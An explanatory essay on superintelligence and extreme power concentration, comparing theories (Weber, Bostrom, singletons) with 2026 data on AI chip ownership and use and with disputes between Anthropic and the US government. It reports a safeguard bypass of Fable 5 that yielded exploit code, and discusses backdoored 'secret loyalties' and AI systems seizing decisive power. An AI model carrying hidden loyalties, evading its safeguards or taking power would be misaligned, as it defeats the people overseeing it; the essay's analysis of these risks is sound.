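# Superintelligence and the concentration of power, compared with control of AI today

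## What do power, concentration and superintelligence mean here?

A few companies and two states, the United States and China, hold most of the specialised chips, data and skilled labour behind advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Frontier developers build the most capable AI models of their day. Hyperscalers, such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, own the largest fleets of data centres. Some companies are both. Some researchers argue that superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive work, would give whoever controls it far more power than any company or state has today. Some add that the systems themselves might end up holding that power. How good a guide the present is to such a future depends partly on the facts and partly on what one counts as power, since a billionaire, a firm with most of a market and a dictator are powerful in different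 ways.

### Power

The best-known definition of power comes from the German sociologist Max Weber. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization, Part III. Economy and Society*, Weber (1922) described power as the probability that a person who deals with others can "carry out his own will despite resistance", whether that probability rests on money, soldiers, charm, a better computer program or anything else. Stead and Hobbs's 2026 essay, *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, borrows from Weber but treats power as an ability rather than a probability. It defines power as an actor's ability to secure outcomes it favours, even against resistance. The mention of resistance matters most, because a company with contented customers can get its way every day without anyone learning how much power it has until somebody objects.

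Weber thought the concept of power very broad, since almost any quality of a person can help to impose a will in some situation. He defined a narrower one, imperative control, as the probability that a given group will obey a specific command. A monopolist who dictates the terms of trade has power but not imperative control. Weber's example is a big bank that can force other banks into a cartel but does not yet command them. It would command them if its managers could give the other banks orders, expect obedience whatever the orders contained, and supervise the result. He allowed that the boundary is blurred in practice, with "all sorts of intermediate steps between mere indebtedness and debt slavery". Today's AI companies mostly have the bank's kind of power, over prices, terms and access. The larger claims about superintelligence are that somebody could move from this kind of power to command.

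A power asymmetry exists when one party can impose outcomes on another that cannot do the same in return. For example, a cloud provider can close a small customer's account but would hardly notice if the customer left. A chip designer and a developer that buys a tenth of its output probably do not have such an asymmetry, because each can hurt the other badly.

Writers on AI often conflate unequal wealth, a large market share and power that nobody can contest. Wealth is unequal. According to *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, more than 800 million people live on less than $3 a day, but no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1% of it. Very rich people can buy newspapers and fund campaigns, but they can still lose a lawsuit, an election or a dispute with the tax office.

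Market share is a separate measure. Nvidia, the American chip designer, had 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, according to Stead and Hobbs. That figure measures buyers' spending in one quarter, but their options if Nvidia abused its position depend on whether they can wait, design their own chips, buy from someone else or persuade a government to step in. Nvidia itself relies on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make its most advanced chips.

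Power is uncontestable when no vote, court, competitor, strike or army can dislodge it. The absolute ruler of a poor country may have such power at home with a modest fortune and no market share. Wealth and market share can help somebody acquire it, and 80,000 Hours expects money to buy political influence, which in turn protects the money. Still, a rise in wealth or market share is evidence only of a possible route to uncontestable power, and showing that the route leads there takes separate evidence.

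### Extreme concentration

Power concentration occurs when a few actors gather power over many people. The term describes a whole society, unlike power asymmetry, which describes a relationship between two parties. For example, most employers can dismiss a worker more easily than the worker can harm them, but a country with a hundred thousand employers, none of which can direct the others, has many power asymmetries and little concentration.

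Stead and Hobbs define extreme, AI-driven concentration of power strictly, and a case must meet all three parts of their definition.

The first is acquisition, which means that AI has to enable a single actor or small group to gain the power. One way is through better access to software. A lead in AI models may develop gradually, rapidly if AI starts to improve itself in one laboratory, or instantly if somebody hacks the systems or seizes them by law or force. Another way is through better access to chips and data centres. A third is to combine AI with an advantage the actor already has, as a government with a large security service could.

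The actor must also use the power in a way that severely disempowers a majority of people. Stead and Hobbs have in mind coups and the capture of governments, the loss of labour income, automated surveillance and military coercion, and control over what people know and believe.

The last part is entrenchment, which other writers call lock-in. People must no longer be able to meaningfully contest or reverse the resulting order. The two authors list what has historically brought rulers down. Rulers depended on generals and officials who might turn on them, and on the population's labour and taxes. Rival states and firms overtook them, their values went out of fashion, and they died. AI could weaken each of these checks, for instance by replacing the officials and workers, or by fixing one set of values in systems that do not age. Societies might also come to depend on these systems too heavily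 to switch them off.

The last part of the definition excludes a lot. Imagine a company, Northlight, whose best model is a year ahead of anyone else's. Within that year it comes to run tax collection, payments and freight across most of the world, and it exploits that position. Countries that try to regulate it lose service for a week and give in. Parliaments pass the budgets that its systems draft, and the news summaries most people read leave out the stoppages. Northlight has acquired power through AI, and most of the world's people have almost no say over the rules they live under. But its data centres are in countries that still have human police and soldiers, and its suppliers can stop shipping chips. In the second year two rivals catch up and customers leave. A group of governments takes over the data centres, and parliaments go back to writing their own budgets. Northlight falls outside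 the definition despite the enormous harm it did, because others could contest its order and eventually did so.

The case might well qualify if Northlight's own model ran the police and the rivals fell further behind each month. It would be hard to say so with confidence at the time, because entrenchment concerns what will be possible later, and many regimes have looked permanent a year before they fell. In practice, an observer can only ask which of the old checks still work.

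The scope of the definition is open to some argument. It includes the phrase "a majority of people", and the essay elsewhere refers to global disempowerment, which suggests that the capture of one country would not be enough. 80,000 Hours is stricter and reserves the term for a situation in which a small number of people make all the important decisions about the future, so even a coup in the most powerful state would be only a step towards it. It expects such power to entrench itself, but treats this as a likely consequence rather than part of the definition. Stead and Hobbs also hold that AI-derived power does harm only when somebody exercises it, which philosophers who object to unchecked power as such would dispute.

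### Owning chips, using them and controlling a model

An AI chip is a processor that carries out vast numbers of simple calculations at once. Compute is the computing capacity that these chips supply, and developers use it to train and run models. To train a model, they run it on enormous quantities of text, images or practice tasks and adjust its internal numbers, a little at a time, until its outputs score better. The resulting numbers are the model's weights. They are stored in a very large file, and anyone who copies the file has copied the model. Running a model means loading the weights onto chips, feeding in a request and computing the answer.

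Running a model no longer looks like a minor expense compared with training it. *Two kinds of test-time scaling* (Tillman, 2026) reports that some models now keep improving as they use more compute on a task, far beyond the most they used on any one task in training. Two organisations with the same weights can therefore get work of quite different quality if one has many more chips.

The owner of the chips is often not their user. A hyperscaler may own a data centre and lease it to a frontier developer, which trains a model there and sells access to a hospital. The developer and the hospital both use the chips, but the developer mainly controls the model, because it holds the weights, decides what aims to train into them, and sets the terms on which anybody may run them. The hyperscaler can stop the model running in its data centre by cutting the power, but it cannot make the model serve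 its own purposes unless it also gets hold of the weights. The hospital can neither cut the power nor redirect the model. With an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, the developer gives up most of its control over use, though a downloader without chips gains little.

A government may own hardly any AI chips and still direct the companies or people that own them, by law or by force. Control can also be hidden. 80,000 Hours describes secret loyalties, in which a model seems to serve its operator while furthering the ends of whoever tampered with its training. The operator would then own the chips and use the model, but be wrong about who controlled it. Figures for "control" of AI compute, such as Stead and Hobbs's statement that Amazon, Microsoft and Google have over two-thirds of the world's, are based on chip counts. They don't show whose models run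 on the chips or on whose instructions.

### Superintelligence, decisive strategic advantage and singleton

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at all intellectual work could design still better machines, since designing machines is itself intellectual work, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow (quoted in Bostrom, *Superintelligence*, 2014). "Intelligence explosion" now covers any rapidly accelerating progress that results when AI systems do the research that improves AI.

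Most of the subject's present vocabulary comes from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford. He uses "superintelligence" to mean an intellect that thinks far better than people do in "virtually all domains of interest", so a program that surpassed every human only at chess or mathematics would not qualify. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, a critique of Bostrom's argument, Benthall (2017) objects that Bostrom never defines intelligence in a measurable way. The complaint is fair, and it means that people may disagree about whether a given system qualifies. Nobody has built a superintelligence yet. Leading forecasters now expect one within years, while others expect it to take decades. Bostrom writes on his web page that it is "presumably not very far off".

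A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the whole world. The idea is not specific to AI, but Bostrom thought an intelligence explosion would be a likely way to gain such an advantage. How large the lead must be depends on the opposition. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry in a reference wiki, notes that technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it, since the dominant party may have to be safe from attack itself. A state that can destroy its rivals but would be destroyed in return has no decisive advantage over them. A state with a decisive advantage could forcibly stop every other AI programme, through threats or war, according to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025).

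*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and can exert effective control over major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. The definition doesn't specify who governs or how, so a singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine that enforces a few background rules and otherwise leaves people alone, or even a moral code that everyone follows because its followers reward one another. All of these would be able to solve global coordination problems, such as arms races.

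A singleton and extreme power concentration are therefore different things. A democratic world republic would be a singleton without taking much power from anyone. Two hostile blocs, each ruled by a clique that its subjects could never remove, would leave most people powerless without forming a singleton. Bostrom's worry about bad singletons still resembles Stead and Hobbs's idea of entrenchment. When a single state goes wrong today, other states may overtake it or intervene, some of its people can emigrate, and better-run societies offer a model for reform. Under a bad singleton, none of this would be possible because there would be no other states.

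Superintelligence does not automatically lead to a decisive advantage or a singleton. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) argues that a power with superintelligence may never get far enough ahead of its competitors, and a holder of a decisive advantage might choose not to use it.

### Obedient systems and systems that rule

If somebody's AI reaches that position, either people hold the power, through systems that obey them, or the systems hold it.

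The obedient case presupposes alignment, meaning that an AI system reliably pursues the aims it was meant to have. *Extreme power concentration a map and research directions*, an online essay, supposes that researchers have solved the alignment problem and argues that the danger remains, because AI that does what its operators want gives them immense power as it replaces the people they used to need. Weber's account of authority helps explain why. He observed that a ruler normally needs a reliable staff to command a large number of people, and that a staff held together only by material interest is relatively unstable, so it usually has to believe that the ruler is legitimate as well. Large undertakings have also needed willing people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, by 80,000 Hours' count, and Amazon takes 1.5 million to run. An AI workforce that needed no persuading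 would remove this long-standing limit on what a few people can do.

In the other case, the AI itself is the powerful actor. AI Safety Book's *What is an AI singleton?* defines an AI singleton as an AI that gains decisive and lasting power over all other AIs and humans. Bostrom argued that the considerations that might stop a human organisation from seizing such power would restrain an AI less. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* replies that an AI with goals need not want power over the world, even if that power would help it achieve those goals.

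The obedient case could also turn into the other one. *The main impact from automated AI production concentration*, an essay about influence over frontier developers, expresses doubt that the people who first held such concentrated influence would remain in control of it. A board that approved every plan its AI proposed, and could no longer follow the reasoning, would still be in charge in name. Under Weber's definition, it would still have power only if it could get its way when the system resisted.

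Better alignment makes it less likely that AI systems take power for themselves. Whether it also protects people from one another depends on whose aims the systems serve. In an example from 80,000 Hours, a military AI trained to obey the head of state could carry out a coup on that person's orders, while one trained to be loyal to the law should refuse.

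## How concentrated is control of AI today?

The number of firms that matter differs between the design, manufacture, ownership and use of AI chips, and so does the quality of the evidence. Hardly any company publishes a full count of its chips, so most of the figures come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that works them out from company accounts, analysts' estimates and satellite images.

*AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI's database of shipments, counts chips in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the same figure for Nvidia's H100. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion uses rated specifications and ignores memory and software, which can matter a good deal.

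### Designing and making the chips

Nvidia's share of chip design depends on the measure used. Stead and Hobbs's figure of 83% for early 2026 is a share of buyers' spending. By computing capacity, Nvidia had 65.5% of the total for the five largest designers in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents that quarter, Google shipped 976,000, and AMD, Amazon and Huawei shipped between 132,000 and 226,000 each. Prices probably explain much of the difference between the two shares. Nvidia's customers pay Nvidia's margin, while Google designs its own TPU chips and pays a supplier, Broadcom, to deliver them.

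Google's TPU output has since grown quickly. Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to about 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the quarter before, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. But measuring by peak operations may understate Nvidia's position in the work that now drives demand. A second Epoch AI index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when a model works as an agent and has to keep a very long text in memory. On that index, Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips supplied about 73% of the capacity of all AI chips sold by mid-2026, compared with 50% of the peak operations, the Russian-language article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports. However, when Epoch AI checked the index with a real model, a Blackwell system managed about half the predicted throughput.

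Manufacturing is more concentrated than design. According to News Anyway's *The New Monopoly Question, Who Owns Compute?* (2026), Nvidia depends on TSMC to make its chips, and the finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the circuit pattern onto silicon and are made only by the Dutch company ASML. ASML does not ship these machines to China. To show the effect, Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that only about 26% of the chips made by the main Chinese manufacturer, SMIC, with its 7-nanometre process worked in September 2026, against 90% at TSMC. Memory is another bottleneck. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's supply of usable high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, is 73 times Huawei's in 2026, and expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028.

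### Owning the chips

Epoch AI estimates that five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, or 5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Almost 4 million of those were its own TPUs, with a confidence interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million. Microsoft had just under 3.5 million H100-equivalents, Amazon about 2.5 million, Meta 2.25 million and Oracle just over 1 million, according to Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026), which uses the same data.

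Amazon, Microsoft and Google have about 55% of the world's AI compute by Epoch AI's count, not over two-thirds, as Stead and Hobbs state. The share passes two-thirds only when Meta and Oracle are included, and Epoch AI's earlier estimate of about two-thirds also covered all five companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold around 63% of the general cloud market, according to News Anyway, but that market includes all rented computing and excludes chips that companies keep for their own use. Epoch AI's count is the better guide to AI compute because it starts from AI chips and its calculations are public.

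Epoch AI has to estimate who owns AI chips, because nobody has counted them in the data centres. It starts by working out the total number of Nvidia chips from the company's revenue and average chip prices. Nvidia also tells investors roughly how much of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest customers. In the quarter that ended in January 2026, slightly over half came from the top five. Financial analysts have published estimates of how that half divides among them, and Epoch AI compares the result with each company's reported capital spending. The analysts had estimated Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre sales at about 11%. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia would have received a falling proportion of Meta's capital spending in a year when Meta was investing heavily in AI. Epoch AI found this implausible and raised Meta's share to about 13%. It assigns the chips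 that Google and Amazon design for themselves to those companies, and all of Huawei's chips to Chinese customers.

Most of the uncertainty intervals in the sales data span a factor of about two, but the ranking of owners is more certain than this suggests. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* warns that the errors are correlated, because if Nvidia sold fewer chips than the model assumes, most of the hyperscalers own fewer. Two companies with overlapping intervals may therefore still be in the right order. "Ownership" is also used loosely here, since outside investors own part of some data centres and lenders hold others as security for debt.

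### Using the chips

In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimated how much compute five leading developers used in December 2025 for research, training and running their models. SpaceXAI was formerly called xAI and has been bought by SpaceX. The last two columns are calculated from the medians, and the final column also assumes that 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation worldwide.

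| Developer | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Share of the five | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28.4% | 10.9% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 25.8% | 9.9% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19.4% | 7.4% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16.3% | 6.2% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10.0% | 3.8% |

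OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind is well within the margin of error. But the evidence for OpenAI is quite good, because the company disclosed that its data centres drew about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. To estimate the number of chips from this figure, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that OpenAI's purchases followed Nvidia's sales mix in each year, allows for a delay between sale and installation, and divides by the power each type of server needs. A separate calculation, based on OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion, gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the 1.74 million in the table. For Anthropic, the main input is a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. Epoch AI widened the interval for Anthropic because a competitor's estimate in a pitch to investors may well be biased.

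For Google DeepMind and Meta, the difficulty is knowing how the parent company divides its chips. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. It uses some of the rest to recommend videos and choose advertisements, and Meta uses a good part of its own compute the same way. DeepMind therefore probably used less than half of Google's chips, the largest fleet in the world, and may have had less compute available than OpenAI, which owns almost no chips.

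OpenAI and Anthropic rent virtually all the computing power they use. OpenAI's main suppliers have been Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic's have been Amazon and Google, so Google supplies a direct competitor of its own AI laboratory. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre of about 300,000 H100-equivalents in Memphis, from SpaceXAI, which also develops frontier models. The agreement includes part of the newer Colossus 2 and costs up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That is about twice Anthropic's total reported spending on compute in 2025. Epoch AI's table of the largest data centres still lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1, with Anthropic as its only user.

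The deal also shows how quickly the December figures go out of date. Colossus 1 has about half the capacity that SpaceXAI used at the end of 2025, and a quarter of what Anthropic used. The contract shifted use of that capacity from SpaceXAI, in the bottom row of the table, to Anthropic, in the middle, without changing who owns the chips.

A smaller ambiguity is whose compute to count when cloud companies run a developer's models for their own customers. When a business buys access to Anthropic's Claude through Amazon, Anthropic pays for the compute, and Epoch AI counts it as Anthropic's. Under OpenAI's 2025 arrangement with Microsoft, OpenAI did not pay for the compute, so Epoch AI leaves it out of OpenAI's total. Including or excluding this compute may change a developer's total by 10% to 25%. The distinction also matters for control, because a developer may be unable to move these chips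 from serving customers to research.

### Two answers from one index

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared percentage shares of all the firms in a market. A market with one firm scores 100², or 10,000, and a market of a hundred equal firms scores 100. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so the index rises when two firms merge, even if the market stays the same size.

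If the five developers are the whole market, the index is

28.4² + 25.8² + 19.4² + 16.3² + 10.0² ≈ 2,200.

Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800. The five developers exceed that threshold, but even five firms of exactly equal size would score 2,000. Nearly all of the developers' score comes from the decision to count five firms, and very little from differences between them. If five more developers each used 300,000 H100-equivalents, the index for all ten would be about 1,500, below the threshold, with no change to the original five.

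The other denominator is all the AI compute in operation. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that chips take one quarter to install, which leaves about 16 million running. The five developers used 38% of those, and their squared shares add up to about 325. If installation takes two quarters, 12 million were running, the five used about half, and their squared shares add up to roughly 580. The rest of the compute went to smaller developers, companies that run open-weight models, and the recommendation systems behind social media feeds. If no other user had more than 3% of the 16 million, together they would add at most about 190 points.

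The five-firm index is useful for comparing companies in the race to build the most capable model, because it excludes companies that use their chips for other purposes. At the end of 2025, none of the five had far more compute than the others. The index is a poor measure of the developers' control of AI as a whole. Their share of worldwide compute is a better one, and it also indicates how much more compute the leaders could obtain by outbidding other users. Epoch AI expects OpenAI and Anthropic in particular to take a growing share.

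Neither calculation covers the companies that own the chips and lease them out. If the index is calculated from owners' shares of the 20 million chips sold, the five hyperscalers alone contribute a little over 1,200, nearly four times the developers' contribution to the worldwide index. This is the relevant figure for the risk that a few companies could refuse to lease compute. The index also treats every firm as independent of the others, but these firms are far from independent.

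### Capital, staff and data

Large technology companies are part-owners of AI developers that rent computing power from them. In *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, Siegler (2026) noted in March that their stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic were large and growing, though none was controlling. Siegler interprets the stakes as hedges, since a hyperscaler whose own models fall behind still profits from another developer's. Microsoft originally exchanged compute for a share of OpenAI's profits, so it could be OpenAI's supplier, investor and competitor at once. A minority stake does not let Microsoft or Amazon choose what a model is trained to do, but it means that fewer AI companies are truly separate than their number suggests.

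Almost no one else can afford to compete. In 2025 Microsoft's capital spending was about $110 billion, Google's about $90 billion and Meta's $72 billion, by Epoch AI's figures, which include some spending unrelated to AI. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection of about $764 billion for the five hyperscalers in 2026. Even for them, money is getting tight. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports that their infrastructure spending has been growing at about 70% a year and their operating cash flow at about 23%. If both trends continued, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Alphabet, Google's parent, has raised $85 billion by selling shares, and companies that used to pay for their chips out of profits may now need outside investors.

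The developers' own compute spending is smaller but rising faster. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone (You, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). OpenAI's spending has been tripling each year.

Skilled staff are harder to measure. Epoch AI keeps a database of AI companies' staff numbers and archives OpenAI's and Anthropic's job advertisements daily, but it is hard to tell from headcounts which companies employ the perhaps few hundred people who can design a frontier training run. Unlike chips, staff can also resign. In 2025 Meta offered top researchers very large pay packages and promised them "industry-leading levels of compute". The promise suggests that researchers go where the chips are, so concentration of compute probably produces some concentration of talent. It also suggests that a rich company that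 starts late can still hire the researchers it needs.

Control of data can't be measured as a market share, because two developers can train on the same public web page without either having less of it. A company can keep its records of how people use its products to itself, but there is no common unit for comparing those records between companies. OpenAI has around a billion users, while Google and Meta have long histories of what people search for and look at. Competitors can also gain some of the value of these records by training on a model's answers. Heffernan cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that Chinese developers recover about half of the American lead in this way. That would make exclusive data a weaker form of control than exclusive chips.

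### The United States and China

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that their share had been falling. Each of the four largest American hyperscalers owned more than all Chinese companies combined. About a quarter of the world's compute belongs to neither Chinese companies nor the five hyperscalers. Epoch AI has no complete breakdown of that quarter, so the American share is above 71% by an unknown amount.

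The 5% figure excludes chips smuggled past US export controls and foreign compute that Chinese companies rent. Epoch AI cites an estimate that over 100,000 Nvidia chips were smuggled in 2024, and doubts that smuggling could add up to the millions needed to close the gap. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria tried to include both smuggled chips and rented compute and arrived at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, compared with the roughly one million that 5% implies.

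A colleague of Zakaria's at ChinaTalk checked the total by estimating that China's chatbots, business software, video generators and surveillance systems need a minimum of about 558,000 H100-equivalents. If only 20% of the Chinese fleet is working at any moment, the fleet comes to 2.8 million. The two estimates agree, and they were made without sharing numbers beforehand, but the second depends heavily on the 20% assumption. At 10% the fleet would be 5.6 million, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million, both within the range the analysis considers reasonable. China's access to compute is probably well above what its companies own. Access is different from ownership, since a Chinese developer that rents chips in another country could lose them if that country changed its law.

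The American lead is much smaller in buildings and electricity. China has about 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity of all kinds and the United States has 56, according to figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis in Világgazdaság's *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* (2026), and a further 50 gigawatts or so is planned or under construction in China. The gap in spending lies in between. Goldman Sachs projected that the four main Chinese companies would spend about $102 billion in 2026, less than a seventh of the American total. China can evidently build data centres but lacks the advanced chips to fill them.

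Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is among the largest AI data centres in China. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated its capacity from satellite images, starting with the cooling units on the roofs. Every watt a chip uses turns into heat, so the number and size of these units indicate how much power a building can supply to its servers. They left out one zone of the campus because its buildings had too little cooling for AI chips. They estimated that the other four buildings had a combined capacity of 286 megawatts. Three of the four seemed to be running, and in one image the fans had coloured ghosting around them, a sign that the blades were turning.

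Cottier and Bye inferred from Huawei's sales at the time each building opened that the Horinger campus held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older model. A 910C is equivalent to about 0.76 of an H100. The total is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest data centre, has about 1.1 million. Horinger has about 7% of that capacity, or about 13% at the top of the interval. Two other Chinese sites may match or slightly exceed Horinger, but the search found none that came near Colossus 2.

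Comparing single sites can mislead, because a country could spread its chips over many medium-sized data centres. Here, though, the ratio of about 14 to 1 happens to be close to the ratio between the five hyperscalers' share of world compute and Chinese companies' share. Companies are also classified by where they have their headquarters, and their chips may be in another country. OpenAI, for example, is due to use a large site in the United Arab Emirates owned by the Emirati company G42. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the Chinese campus will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. By then Meta's Hyperion data centre should have about 3.7 million, if Meta builds it on schedule.

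## What can AI companies and states make each other do today?

Weber defined power as the ability to get one's way even when others resist, so owning a large share of the world's chips is only a means to power. Several AI companies and governments resisted one another's demands in 2026. The record of these disputes, which includes threats, court rulings and concessions, comes mostly from the United States, and much of it concerns Anthropic.

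### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The US government at first asked developers for cooperation. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directing the security agencies to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. A developer could ask officials to assess an unreleased model, give the government up to 30 days' access before any other trusted partner, and choose those partners jointly with officials. Under the order, nothing in these provisions authorised a mandatory licence.

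A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards. Mythos 5, which has fewer, went only to a small group of organisations that use it to defend computer systems. Officials had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release, according to an Axios report cited in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

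In a letter on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export law to require Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, even a foreign employee in its American offices (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. LBC (2026) reported that it asked Amazon's cloud division to revoke access for "all users in all regions". One official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and argued that applying the same standard to every developer would halt nearly all new releases.

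The order followed a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a prompting method that bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding. Amazon's position was unusual, since it invests in Anthropic and is one of its main suppliers of compute.

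The government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Both models were available again on 1 July, 19 days after the order. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on the release of future models, according to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding work more often.

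The government largely prevailed over a company that had just turned down a request to pause, obtaining the withdrawal, tighter safeguards and a say in later releases. It is much less clear whether the government acted lawfully. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department had said that remote use of cloud software is not an export. As Mayer Brown points out, Congress was still considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that the department lacked this authority. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, but the government lifted the controls less than three weeks after imposing them. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the argument of the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, who concluded that the United States has enormous power over frontier AI and no coherent law on when to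 use it.

OpenAI had planned to open its GPT-5.6 model to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, but without an order, it instead released the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it shared with officials. The administration approved a broad launch about two weeks later. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that such requests are voluntary in name only, because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. The think tank is critical of the administration but accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

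The administration finished the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. In October, Conner still could not establish which models the framework covered or who had access to the text (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026). According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), the large companies had read it but most open-source developers had not. A rule meant to restrain the leading developers may therefore also protect them, because newcomers cannot prepare for requirements they have not seen.

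A later agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, requires less of the companies. Several of them signed it on 29 September, committing to internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. The accord has no formal means of enforcement (Baker Botts, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026). On 3 December the signatories agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a first meeting of the board committees by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

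### The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses"

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began earlier and is still in the courts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's main model, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

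These restrictions gave Anthropic limited control. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records that they existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the Pentagon used the model. It wanted the Pentagon to promise to follow them, but the Pentagon would not let a supplier ask for such a promise. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company that other vendors would never hold "any veto power" over his department.

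At that meeting, on 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, he said, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might spy on or sabotage government systems. It might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The court later observed that the two threats were hard to reconcile, because the Pentagon would be treating the company as a danger to national security in one case and as essential in the other.

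Anthropic refused, and on 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. Within a day OpenAI had signed a contract to provide AI on the Pentagon's classified systems.

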